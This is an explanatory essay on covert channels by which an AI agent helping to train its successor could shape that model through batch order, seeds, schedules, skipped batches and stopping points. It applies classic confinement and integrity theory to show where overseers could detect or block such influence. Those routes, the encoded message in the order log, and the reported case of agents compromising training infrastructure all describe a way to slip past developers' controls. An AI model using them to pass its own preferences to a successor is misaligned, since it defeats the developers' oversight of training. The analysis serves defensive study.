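# Covert timing channels between an AI system and the successor it helps to train

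## How a model is trained and what its sequence leaves open

A covert timing channel conveys information through the timing of events, using a mechanism that nobody designed for that purpose. Computer security researchers have studied such channels since the 1970s. The channels are now relevant to AI development because developers use AI systems to help build newer ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026), for example, reports that the Codex team used early versions of that coding model to debug its own training and manage its deployment. A successor is a model whose training an earlier AI system partly runs, plans or supplies. Developers may forbid the earlier system to alter the successor's training data but still let it decide when the successor trains on each part. Whether that remaining control could pass on a disposition, meaning a stable tendency in behaviour such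 as a preference, habit or loyalty, depends on how training works.

### Weights, loss and steps

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. Each strength is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as the repeated adjustment of these weights in response to the model's mistakes. Nobody writes the model's behaviour by hand, so any disposition the successor has comes from the final values of its weights.

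A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the loss is a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights a little in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far.

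Suppose a toy model has a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 1 the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56.

Working out the gradient over an entire dataset for every such move would cost far too much. So the training program takes a batch, a small group of examples, averages their gradients and moves the weights once. That is one step. A full pass through the dataset is an epoch. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, a paper about attackers who tamper with the order of data, give the standard rule, which amounts to

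θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇Lₖ(θₖ)

where θₖ stands for all the weights before step k, η for the learning rate, Lₖ for the average loss on the k-th batch, and ∇ for the gradient.

Under this rule, the order of the batches affects training, but the order of examples within a batch does not, apart from rounding errors, because the rule averages over the batch. The program computes the gradient of batch k at θₖ, the weights produced by all the earlier steps, so the same batch will generally push the weights in a somewhat different direction if it comes at another point in the run. The rule alone does not determine whether those differences disappear over a long run or have a lasting effect.

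### The stages of a real run

Developers train a language model in stages, and each stage starts from the weights the last one produced. The Allen Institute for AI has published one such run in unusual detail. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, code and intermediate weights for models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The Olmo 3 models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. A batch held about 4 million tokens for the smaller model, which makes roughly 1.5 million steps, and about 8 million for the larger one. The smaller model's learning rate rose to a peak of 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell to a tenth of that, so a batch near the end had its update scaled by a much smaller factor than it would have had near the peak. The team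 planned pretraining as a single epoch, so apart from text repeated on purpose, the model met each document only once, with no second pass in a different order to even out the effects of the first.

Midtraining follows, on a smaller and more selective mix of data. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pretraining and usually longer than fine-tuning, that favours specialised data such as code, mathematics and instructions while keeping some general text. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, followed by a further 50 or 100 billion that included long documents.

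Fine-tuning then trains the model on examples of the behaviour the developers want. The Olmo team first used worked demonstrations, then pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure rewards or penalises them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. *Controllable AI* (2026) points out that this stage optimises the model over its own outputs instead of fixed targets.

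The effects of order can be cleanly separated from those of content only where the training data are fixed in advance. In pretraining, midtraining and demonstration-based fine-tuning, the examples already exist, so researchers can rearrange them without changing a word. In reinforcement learning, only the prompts exist beforehand. If a prompt is moved later, a differently trained model answers it, so the text used in the update changes too.

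### Shuffles and seeds

A training program normally shuffles its examples so that the batch gradient equals, on average, the gradient over the whole dataset. Shumailov and colleagues show that this holds if every batch is equally likely to come up at a given step. The average is taken over all the orders the shuffle could produce, but a real run uses only one of them, and the gradient of any single batch can be far from the average. Shumailov and colleagues add that training procedures assume random sampling, but that people rarely test or enforce it in practice.

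A computer's "random" shuffle is produced by a fixed calculation that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed and software give the same shuffle every time. The seed often controls other random choices too, especially the starting values of the weights, so the effect of order is easy to misread.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports how much the final loss varied when a model of 300 million weights was trained on 200 million tokens, five times in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs give a rough estimate at best, but data order alone produced about as much scatter as the starting weights did. These results cover only loss, and the difference in loss between two models may be a poor guide to how differently they behave.

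*PolyPythias* (2025) covers more runs and more measures, but it cannot separate the effects of starting weights and data order because one seed set both. Across fifty pretraining runs, on models of 14 million to 410 million weights, training mostly followed the same course, with a few outliers.

The opposite mistake also occurs. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, discloses that its seed setting changed the starting weights but not the data shuffle. The three runs in each group therefore appeared independent but went through the data in the same order. A one-line change to the code would fix this.

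Developers can record the sequence. *OLMo* (2024), the report on an earlier model in the Olmo series, came with tools for reproducing the complete data order and seeing which data the model was trained on at each step.

### Bits and covert channels

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two batches, A and B, can go in two orders, so whoever picks the order can record one bit (AB for yes, BA for no) without changing either batch. Three batches can go in six orders, enough to record about 2.6 bits, and the number of orders grows very fast as more batches are added.

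Such a use of order would be a covert channel. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examined how to stop a program from leaking its user's data, and applied the term to channels "not intended for information transfer at all". *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) uses the US Defense Department's definition, a channel that lets a program transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. Under that definition, whether an influence counts as covert depends partly on what the developers have forbidden.

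Shmatikov's *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* describes timing channels as those that convey information by when something happens rather than what happens. In a simple example from Gligor, two programs share one processor but are forbidden to communicate. They have agreed on a list of moments, and at each one the sender runs if the next bit is a 1 and stays idle if it is a 0. The receiver cannot run while the sender is running, so it gets the bit from whether it had to wait. The programs never exchange a message directly, and reading every file on the machine would not reveal the communication.

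In training, the corresponding contrast is between content and order. An AI system that writes slanted examples for its successor uses the content channel, and a reader of the examples has at least some chance of noticing the slant. The ordering channel is the influence of the order in which a given set of examples is presented, with time measured in training steps. Gligor's receiver has the code and monitors for the signal, but a successor has neither the code nor access to the training log. The order can affect the successor only by changing its weights, so a bit that an observer could read from the log may never reach the model.

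### A thousand approved batches

Suppose an agent, an AI system acting on its own within a training pipeline, receives 1,000 batches. Reviewers have read and approved every example in them. The agent may choose only the order in which the successor trains on the batches. It may not edit, drop or repeat an example, or move one to another batch. The number of possible orders has 2,568 digits.

At the batch size of the smaller Olmo 3 model, those batches would hold about 4 billion tokens. That is less than 0.1 percent of its pretraining data, or about 4 percent of the midtraining mix.

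The restriction is deliberately severe, and it rules out much of what "data order" covers in the research literature. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an attacker who rearranges whole batches from one who also moves examples between batches and from one who replaces examples with others from the dataset. Only rearranging whole batches is pure reordering. Moving examples between batches changes batch composition, meaning which examples the program averages together in a step. Replacing examples is selection, a choice of what the model trains on. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) uses "ordering" for the sequence of a fixed set of examples, but rearranging single examples also changes which of them share a batch, and the paper treats the grouping and the sequence as one object. A result about moving or replacing examples does not automatically apply to the agent, whose 1,000 batches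 are sealed.

The question is whether this agent's ordering can make the successor more likely to have a disposition that the agent prefers and the developers did not ask for.

"More likely" here means more likely than under a random order. Suppose we train many successors on the same 1,000 batches, each with a fresh random order and fresh starting weights, and a share p₀ of them have the disposition. We then train many more in the order the agent chose, again from fresh starting weights, and a share p₁ have it. The agent has succeeded if p₁ is greater than p₀, even if some successors trained in its order lack the disposition. Showing that the agent's order leads to different weights, or to a worse model, would not be enough.

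The investigator also has to choose the disposition before testing. Any two groups of models will differ in some trait, so an investigator who tests for hundreds of traits and then reports the one that differed learns very little about the agent's control.

### Deliberate, optimised and accidental influence

An unwanted effect of order could come about in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

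The agent could be a deliberate sender that wants the successor to share some disposition and picks the training order for that purpose. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of risks to test for, includes the general behaviour as "Successor System Manipulation", defined as actions by which a model tries to influence the development or training of future systems so that its own goals, values or capabilities persist. The entry on data poisoning there concerns content and selection, such as planted examples or attempts to steer which data the developers keep. A sender that could change only the order would need a way to predict which of an enormous number of possible sequences leads to the disposition it wants, which is harder to obtain. Evidence for a deliberate sender would have to show both the motive and that ability.

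An optimisation process could also produce useful orderings without anything intending it. LeDoux describes a teacher model that supplies data to a student and that developers train, directly or indirectly, on how well the student performs. If some sequences make the student learn faster, training will favour teachers that produce them, whether or not the teacher represents what it is doing. Any disposition that those sequences also encourage would be a side effect. LeDoux adds that if each student becomes the next teacher, the same selection acts again in every generation. There may be no plan for an investigator to discover. This process requires many rounds in which the student's results affect how the teacher orders the data, so an agent that arranges 1,000 batches once and never learns the outcome would not undergo this selection. It is also unclear whether the side effects would favour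 what the agent prefers, since the reward is for the student's performance.

The remaining possibility is that the order affects the model by accident. LeDoux holds that the particular shuffle has left uncontrolled effects in every model trained on shuffled data. If the order is truly random, these effects are part of p₀ and do not tend to favour the agent. But an agent can choose an order for a practical reason, such as sorting the batches by source so that the files load faster. That order is not random and would be much the same in every run, so any bias it introduced would recur. Repeating the training with different starting weights would not reveal the bias, for the same reason that comparing the three runs with the shared shuffle could not reveal the effect of their common order.

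## The confinement problem and how it applies to training

The agent with the thousand approved batches is in much the same position as a program that Lampson described in 1973. A customer runs somebody else's program, which Lampson calls the service, on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its job, but the customer does not want it to pass the data to the service's owner.

Lampson distinguishes this from the risk that the service does its job badly. The customer can see wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to constrain the service so that it cannot leak. The constraint has to hold for any program, including one written to get around it.

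### Locks, bills and a busy machine

Some of Lampson's examples are obvious, such as a service that writes the data into its owner's files. Others use features that few people would think of as a means of communication.

Many systems stop one program from opening a file while another has it open for writing. The service can open a file for writing to signal a 1 and close it to signal a 0, and the owner's program reads the bit by trying to open the same file. The service uses a second file to signal that a bit is ready, and the owner's program uses a third to acknowledge it. The two programs can thus pass a stream of bits without writing to any of the files.

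The bill for the service can also leak data, since the service's owner gets a copy. Lampson estimates that a strict format would limit the leak to between a few bits and tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

In Lampson's last example, the service leaks information by varying how much it computes relative to how much it reads and writes, or how often it makes the system fetch memory pages from disk. Another program detects the resulting changes in the machine's speed. Other users' work adds noise, but he argues that a suitable code will get the information through reliably as long as the service has any effect on the speed, though possibly at a very low rate.

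In *Timing Channels* (1990), Van Vleck recalls telling a colleague, Bob Mullen, in about 1976 that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter on Multics, a time-sharing system with strict access controls. A few days later Mullen showed him two programs running on a large, normally loaded machine at MIT. A phrase typed into one came out of the other a few seconds later, with an occasional X in place of a letter. The sender signalled by reading some pages of a public file and not others, and the receiver timed its own reads to tell which pages were already in memory. Both programs did only what the system allowed, as would an agent that signalled through an order it was permitted to choose.

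Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds: storage that one program writes and another reads, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels such as the load on the machine. Millen explains in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that researchers now call both storage and timing channels covert, and treat legitimate channels as information hiding, in which two parties are allowed to communicate but one hides forbidden material in the permitted content.

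Under Lampson's original scheme, the agent's ordering may not be a covert channel. If the developers ask the agent for an order, the order is a permitted output, like the bill, and it carries any influence on the successor's disposition. If they ask only for fast file loading and the order changes as a by-product, it is closer to the load on the machine. The policy-based definition that Gligor uses covers both cases, provided the developers have forbidden the influence.

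### Lampson's conditions, applied to a pipeline

A confined program must be memoryless, keeping nothing from one call to the next. If it also calls no other program, it cannot leak. Lampson calls this total isolation and regards it as impractical, because even reading a file involves a call to the operating system. An agent isolated this way could neither influence the successor nor help to train it.

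Memorylessness protects training less than it protects Lampson's customer. A memoryless service cannot save data for a later call, but an agent's preferences are in its weights before the call begins, and clearing its memory does not remove them.

Lampson's next rule, transitivity, is that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. In a training pipeline, an agent barred from choosing the order must therefore not be able to hand the choice to a script it wrote or to a second agent.

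The operating system cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it. Lampson thought a trustworthy one was possible because the number of channels is finite, so the designers could list and block them all. But he conceded that there was probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Lampson proposed blocking legitimate and covert channels by masking, in which the caller determines everything that the confined program puts into them. Even the bill can be set by the customer, which Lampson points out is how purchase orders work. The vendor publishes its terms, the customer works out the price, and the vendor can refuse the job. The operating system must enforce masking by making the program's behaviour match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses.

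In training, masking would mean that the developers fix the order of the batches themselves or adopt a rule from which anyone can compute it. Enforcement would mean that the training software checks that the batches arrive in that order. The developers would then lose whatever they hoped to gain by letting the agent choose the order. Lampson's less demanding alternative, for a customer who can accept some leakage, is to limit the channel's capacity, which is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably.

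### Lipner's virtual clock

In *A Comment on the Confinement Problem* (1975), Lipner replied that storage and time needed different treatment. For storage, he relied on formal security rules, chiefly one that stops a program with access to secret data from writing anywhere less secret. According to Purdue University's lecture notes *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, applying such a rule requires designers to identify everything in the system that can store information, which is difficult but possible.

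Time is harder to control, because a program can estimate it without permission. According to notes from UT Austin, it can read a clock or count the instructions it has executed. Lipner proposed giving each program a virtual time that depends only on its own activity. Crowell, Ng and colleagues explain in *The Confinement Problem* (2013) that a function would then have to appear to take the same time whatever other programs were doing. That is hard to arrange when programs share processors and disks. Users can also still look at a clock outside the system. Lipner concluded that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing the covert channel seemed to carry "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

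Ordinary training already gives the successor something very like Lipner's virtual time, and at no extra cost. In synchronous training, each step waits for all of its gradients, and the weights change only when a step takes place. Suppose the agent makes the machines sit idle for an hour between steps 400 and 401. Step 401 then starts from the same weights, uses the same batch and produces the same result as it would have without the delay. (Asynchronous training, in which workers apply updates without waiting for one another, is different, because there speed affects the result.)

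Lipner's clock does not close the ordering channel. It hides how long things take, but the agent influences the successor by choosing which batch the successor trains on at each step.

### Is batch order a timing channel?

The US Defense Department's criteria, which Gligor quotes, define a storage channel as one where a process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another process reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a resource, which changes the response time another process observes. Gligor keeps the distinction for consistency with the criteria but holds that the two types do not differ fundamentally in theory. Wray (1991), in *An analysis of covert timing channels*, also questions the division and discusses channels with features of both.

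The best-known hard case involves a disk arm that sweeps across the disk in one direction, serving requests as it reaches them, and then sweeps back. In UC Davis' *Covert Channels*, a set of lecture slides, two virtual machines called High and Low share the disk. Low reads from cylinder 150, which leaves the arm there. High then reads from cylinder 140 to send a 1, or from 162 to send a 0. Finally, Low requests cylinders 139 and 161 together. The arm reaches 139 first if High read from 140, because it is moving down, and 161 first if High read from 162. Low gets the bit from the order in which its two requests come back, so it needs no clock.

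This is a storage channel by the usual definition because it involves no timer. But Low could also time the two requests and see which took longer, and the channel would work the same way. For that reason, UC Davis defines a timing channel by a "temporal or ordering relationship" among accesses to a shared resource. Karger, Mason and colleagues call almost the same arrangement a storage channel in the patent *System and method for reducing storage channels in disk systems*. Millen, who finds the classification problem funny, suggests "a timing channel with a storage exploitation" and then a storage channel with a timing exploitation.

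Batch order is also hard to classify. It is not a timing channel under the Defense Department's definition, because the successor observes no response times. If the agent writes its chosen order to a file that the training program reads, it looks more like a storage channel. Under the UC Davis definition it is a timing channel, because only the order of accesses varies. Gligor also suggests using the term "timing channel" when the parties share a time reference. The step number might serve as one, although the successor never consults it.

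The choice of label matters mainly because it suggests a defence. For example, blurring a computer's clock would not hinder an agent that signals through the order of batches, but removing its permission to write the list of batches would. Lipner thought this kind of control required few resources.

### Looking for what the agent can change

Richard Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, from the early 1980s, is a method for searching a system for both kinds of channel. In Gligor's description, the analyst makes a table of the operations that programs can perform and the variables they share, and marks which operations can read or modify each variable. The analyst then adds indirect readings. If one operation reads x, and another sets x according to the value of y, the first operation indirectly reads y. A variable is a potential channel if one party can modify it, another can read it, and the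 rules forbid the first to inform the second.

In training, the sender is the agent, and the receiver is the successor's weights together with the update rule that changes them. The batch queue is the main shared resource, the step count replaces the clock, and the training software plays the role of the operating system. The table below applies the method to the agent with 1,000 sealed batches.

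| Resource | Can the agent change it? | Can it affect the successor's weights? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the examples | No | Yes | Closed |
| Grouping of examples into batches | No | Yes | Closed |
| Order of the batches | Yes | Yes | Potential channel |
| Learning rate applied to a given batch | Indirectly, through the order | Yes | Part of the ordering channel |
| Pauses between steps | Possibly | Only in asynchronous training | Closed in synchronous training |
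| Log of the order used | Indirectly, through the order | No | Readable by people and other programs |

The agent's influence over the learning rate is easy to miss. The agent cannot change the schedule, which assigns a rate to each step number, but it can determine whether a batch gets a large or small update by placing it early or late. The step that adds indirect readings is meant to catch such dependencies.

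A later agent with access to the log could also use a shared code to read a message that an earlier agent had encoded in the order. That would be a covert channel of exactly Lampson's kind, with a deliberate sender and receiver, and it would work even if the order had no effect on the successor.

A table like this can miss real channels and include harmless ones. Gligor compares a matrix built from the reference manuals for Xenix, a version of Unix, with an automated analysis of the source code. For one of the three variables in the matrix, the manuals omitted about half of the relevant operations. Documentation for a training pipeline could easily omit a data loader's caching or retry behaviour. A tool that traced information flows in a secure system called SCOMP left 68 cases that it could not prove harmless, and only 14 of them caused covert channels. "Potential channel" in the table therefore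 means only that the order can reach the weights. Experiments are needed to determine whether an agent could use it to produce a disposition.

The ordering channel is most worth analyzing where developers have restricted an agent's other ways of passing information to its successor. Gligor's guide sets aside channels that only trusted administrators could exploit, because such people usually have more effective ways to disclose secrets. Likewise, an agent that can freely rewrite the training examples has little need to send information through their order.

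### From secrets getting out to influence getting in

Lampson's customer fears that a program will leak a secret, whereas the developers fear that the agent will influence its successor. These problems are not exact opposites. Purdue University's *Integrity* observes that a program cannot leak information it has not read, but can introduce bad information without reading any. Limiting what the agent knows about the developers' plans may therefore make it harder for the agent to influence the successor, but it does not remove the influence of a preference the agent already has.

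Computer security treats this second problem as one of integrity. Kenneth Biba set out the founding model in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). He says a system has integrity if it can be trusted to follow a well-defined code of behaviour, whether or not the code is a good one. Improper modification, or sabotage, can be direct, as when one program overwrites another's data, or indirect, as when a program uses data or procedures that a malicious program supplied. Biba compares the indirect kind to poison hidden in food. A harmful ordering of training batches would also be indirect sabotage, but each batch would be harmless when examined alone.

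One of Biba's policies, the low-water mark, gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. When program s reads data o, its level becomes

il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))

where il is the level before the reading and il′ the level after it. A program may modify only things at or below its own level, so nothing can end up with a higher level than the information that went into it.

Suppose the text of the batches has a high level because reviewers approved it, but the agent has a low level because nobody has verified its preferences. The batch order it writes is then also low. The training program falls to that level when it reads the order, and can then produce only a low-level successor. If this successor arranges the batches for the next model, that model is low too. Biba found the policy awkward because a program's level can never rise again unless someone reinitialises it.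 Here, reinitialising would mean repeating the training with an order from a trusted source.

Taken literally, the policy would also give a low level to every model pretrained on web pages written by strangers, no matter how little any one page affected the model. The policy is more useful for tracking where an influence came from than for judging its size.

Biba's model also assumes that someone has already verified that the system behaves properly, so sabotage is a departure from a known standard. There is no such standard during training, because every step is meant to change the model. The agent's ordering can instead be judged against p₀, the share of successors that acquire the disposition under random orders.

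### Noninterference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a more exact criterion in 1982. In the plain wording of SRI, the research institute where the theory originated, one part of a system does not interfere with another if none of its actions can influence what the other later sees. Gligor gives the formal version. Let w be any sequence of inputs that ends with a request from user Y, and let Y(w) be the reply. Let w/X be the same sequence with all of user X's inputs deleted. Then X does not interfere with Y if

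Y(w) = Y(w/X)

for every such w.

In training, X is the agent and Y is someone who questions the finished successor. Deleting the agent's inputs leaves the batches unordered, so the comparison needs a default order, such as a shuffle from a seed the developers chose. Noninterference then requires the successor to answer every possible question exactly as it would have under the default, whatever order the agent submits.

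Real training would almost certainly fail this test. A different batch order generally gives slightly different weights, and among all possible questions there will be some on which the answers differ. So a failure shows only that the order has some effect, not that p₁, the share under the agent's order, exceeds p₀. A pipeline could pass by discarding the agent's order and sorting the batches into a fixed one, but then the agent would have no say in the order.

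The criterion is more helpful for delayed influence because it covers every later reply, however long after the input. Goguen and Meseguer showed that one can check noninterference by asking whether Y could distinguish the system's states before and after each of X's inputs, either immediately or after any further inputs. By that standard, two successors that pass all the same tests today are not equivalent if identical fine-tuning would later make them behave differently. Testing the model at the end of the agent's batches could miss such a difference.

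### A receiver that does not decode

In all the classical examples, the receiver is trying to receive the signal, even when the concern is integrity. Gligor describes a cheque-printing program with a hidden malicious component. A user with no authority over payments signals to that component through a covert channel, and the component decodes the signal and issues the cheques.

Lampson's claim that a code can overcome any amount of noise depends on the sender and receiver cooperating. The sender might repeat each bit a thousand times, and the receiver take the majority. A successor does no such decoding during training. The update rule processes every batch in the same way, and small effects accumulate only if they push the weights in compatible directions. Without a shared code, the agent can pass on a disposition only if some order of the training data produces it through the update rule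 alone, and for some dispositions no such order may exist.

In another respect, the agent's task is easier. It succeeds if it makes a disposition more likely, whereas a spy stealing an encryption key needs every bit to be right. Whether the successor has a particular disposition is also a yes-or-no matter, so a channel far too slow to carry a document might still be enough. The small message criterion, a test of whether a short message can get through in a given time and how accurately, therefore fits this case better than capacity does.

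## What an agent can control in an automated training pipeline

In a real pipeline, the order of a successor's training data depends on many separate decisions in several programs, usually made with speed or cost in mind. An agent that writes the code or runs the jobs could make any of these decisions, even though nobody gives it 1,000 sealed batches to put in order.

Some of these decisions are pure reordering, batch composition or selection. Others are scheduling, which here means deciding when training runs, how long it lasts and how large its steps are, without referring to any particular training example. The table groups ten common decisions by their apparent type and lists their less obvious effects.

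| Decision | Main kind | What else it can change |
|---|---|---|
| File order | Pure reordering, if the files hold finished batches | The examples themselves, if the software cuts them afterwards |
| Shuffle seed | Pure reordering, if whole batches are shuffled | Batch composition, if single examples are shuffled |
| Grouping of examples | Batch composition | How much each example counts in the average |
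| Mix of sources over time | Batch composition | Selection, if the totals change |
| Order of stages | Pure reordering, if each stage keeps its batches | Any text the model generates during training |
| Learning-rate schedule | Scheduling | How strongly each source affects the weights |
| Job start time | Scheduling | Selection, if the job reads whatever files are ready |
| Restarts | Scheduling | Selection, if batches are skipped or repeated |
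| Stopping point | Scheduling | Selection, because the remaining batches go unused |
| Which finished run is kept | Selection, but of models and not examples | Nothing within any one run |

### From stored files to batches

Pretraining data start as large files of documents. A program converts the text into tokens, joins the documents end to end with a marker between them, and cuts the result into examples of equal length. For the first OLMo model, the Allen Institute for AI used examples of 2,048 tokens.

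When the training program joins documents and cuts the text into examples, one example can contain the end of one document and the start of the next. Unless the software prevents it, the model uses the first document as context when it predicts the second. An agent that sorts the files before they are joined therefore affects the content of the examples, because it decides which documents are next to each other. Reviewers who approved every document would not have seen these combinations. If the agent does the sorting after the program has formed the batches, it changes only the order of the batches.

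An agent that sets the random seed for shuffling has crude control over the order of the training data. Programs usually shuffle individual examples, so a new seed changes both their order and which ones share a batch. The agent cannot use the seed to put a given example at a given step. But computing a shuffle takes very little computation compared with training on it, so an agent could compare the orders that many seeds produce and pick one. A reviewer would see only a number in a configuration file that looks much like any other seed.

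An agent could also change the grouping while trying to save time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, describes a pilot in which people used either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both Anthropic models, to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight.

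A standard way to speed up such a script is to put examples of similar length in the same batch, though the pilot may or may not have used it. Programs often pad short examples with blanks to match the longest one in the batch, so grouping by length wastes less computing on blanks. It also changes the mix of examples in each batch. If the short examples come mostly from one source, that source now fills whole batches.

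An agent that controls how examples are grouped into batches can change how much each one counts in training without editing, removing or repeating any of them. Many training programs average the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so a 100-token answer makes up a tenth of the average in a batch of 1,000 tokens but only a hundredth in a batch of 10,000.

### How moving data changes the proportions

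Developers often vary the mix of sources during a run, for example by saving code or mathematics for the end. People describe this as a choice of order, but it can easily change how much of each source the model reads. If each batch holds B tokens and wₛ(k) is the share of batch k that comes from source s, the model reads

Nₛ = B × Σₖ wₛ(k)

tokens from that source over the whole run.

If code makes up 10 percent of every batch in a midtraining run of 100 billion tokens, the model trains on 10 billion tokens of code. Suppose an agent instead moves the emphasis on code "later" by raising its share steadily from 10 percent at the start to 50 percent at the end. The average share is then 30 percent, so the model trains on 30 billion tokens of code and 20 billion fewer tokens of everything else. If only 20 billion tokens of code are available, the program must repeat some of them.

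The agent could instead keep the total at 10 billion by raising the share from zero to 20 percent. That would remove the selection, but each batch would still have a different mix from before. Changing the mix over time is pure reordering only if every batch comes from a single source, or if the batches already had different mixes and the agent only rearranges them.

Moving data between stages has a similar effect. A source of 10 billion tokens would make up less than 0.2 percent of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens but a tenth of its 100 billion midtraining tokens. Moving it from pretraining to midtraining would greatly increase its share of each batch without changing the total number of training tokens.

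An agent that can change only the learning-rate schedule, and not the batches, can still make the model's weights move further on one data source than on another. Suppose a run uses source A for its first half and source B for its second, while the learning rate falls linearly from its peak to a tenth of the peak. The rate averages 77.5 percent of the peak in the first half and 32.5 percent in the second, so source A supplies half of the tokens but gets about 70 percent of the summed learning rate. This share is only a rough measure of influence, because the gradients also differ in size and later steps can undo earlier ones.

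### Starting, restarting and stopping

A late start can matter even in synchronous training if the job reads whatever files are in a folder when it begins. A job that starts on Monday may miss documents that arrive on Tuesday. Some software also takes its random seed from the clock when nobody supplies one, so the start time can determine how the data is shuffled.

Machine failures interrupt long runs, so the training program saves checkpoints, copies of the weights from which it can resume. A checkpoint also needs to record the run's position in the data. Otherwise, the resumed run may repeat or skip some batches.

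When the loss suddenly jumps, engineers commonly return to an earlier checkpoint and skip the batches that came just before the jump. At the smaller Olmo 3 model's batch size, 500 batches contain about 2 billion tokens, which is a tiny part of pretraining but 2 percent of the midtraining mix. An agent allowed to decide when to skip batches can drop data even if it has no permission to edit the dataset.

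Permissions that look harmless separately can also give an agent more control when combined. If the agent with 1,000 approved batches could choose their order and stop the run after 900, it could put the 100 it wanted to exclude at the end, and the successor would never train on them. Stopping early would also cut off the steps with the lowest learning rates, unless somebody adjusted the schedule.

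Finally, an agent may train several versions and decide which one becomes the successor. This doesn't change any of the training runs, but it lets the agent choose among results that differ because of random variation.

A rule against editing the training data covers very little of what an agent can control in an automated training pipeline. An agent with ordinary engineering permissions could do much more than reorder the data, so evidence that reordering alone has a weak effect would not show that the agent has little influence.

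### How much of the work AI systems do

Epoch AI, a research group, has divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Most public information about work inside AI laboratories is less systematic.

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI had gone beyond using early Codex models to debug their own training. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model from a fairly underspecified prompt. Post-training covers the stages after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. An agent doing that work without detailed instructions would plausibly have to make many of the choices in the table on its own. OpenAI also says its researchers use Sol throughout development, from debugging and optimising training systems to running experiments.

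The agents still needed a lot of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which summarises OpenAI's own figures, reports that high-level planning by agents remained rare. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention. But an intervention does not mean that a person checked every setting, since someone fixing a crashed job may never look at the order of the files.

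An incident at OpenAI that summer also suggests that a list of granted permissions may understate what an agent can do. Help Net Security reports that on July 20 the company shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. (A container is a software environment meant to keep a program apart from the rest of the system.) Some training later resumed under tighter restrictions. The incident is not evidence that agents tampered with the order of any data.

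Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret. According to The Decoder's summary, the company says that Claude can handle incremental work between major changes of approach, and that humans make only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's list in which Claude is "leading" 26 percent of AI development tasks. The two figures must measure different things, and neither shows how often Claude decides how a training run reads its data.

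In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Outsiders cannot easily check the details. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

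Researchers outside the companies are also giving agents substantial training projects. OpenRSI is building a benchmark in which agents try to improve on open model-development projects. One of its pretraining tasks trains models with 550 million to about 2.5 billion weights. Each run uses 18,432 H100 GPU-hours, equivalent to 256 chips running for three days. Such projects could eventually show which pipeline settings agents change when given the choice.

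### Running a pipeline and inventing a method

An agent that controls a pipeline may not know how to use that control. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI of whether agents could invent a new post-training method. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their work with a recent human-made method, absent from their training data, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

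Neither agent came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of it, but its technique slowed training considerably. The figure was 15 percent once the researchers compared scores at similar running times and excluded out-of-scope improvements. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data did better but still fell short, so they also found it difficult to carry out a known idea.

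This matters for a deliberate sender, which would need to know which orders produce the disposition it wants. No one has published a recipe it could copy, and the Epoch result suggests that the models of mid-2026 would have found it hard to discover one. That evidence is indirect because the test concerned a different problem and one human method, and Owen and Bye stress how quickly scores have risen. The result also has no bearing on accidental effects, which require no discovery.

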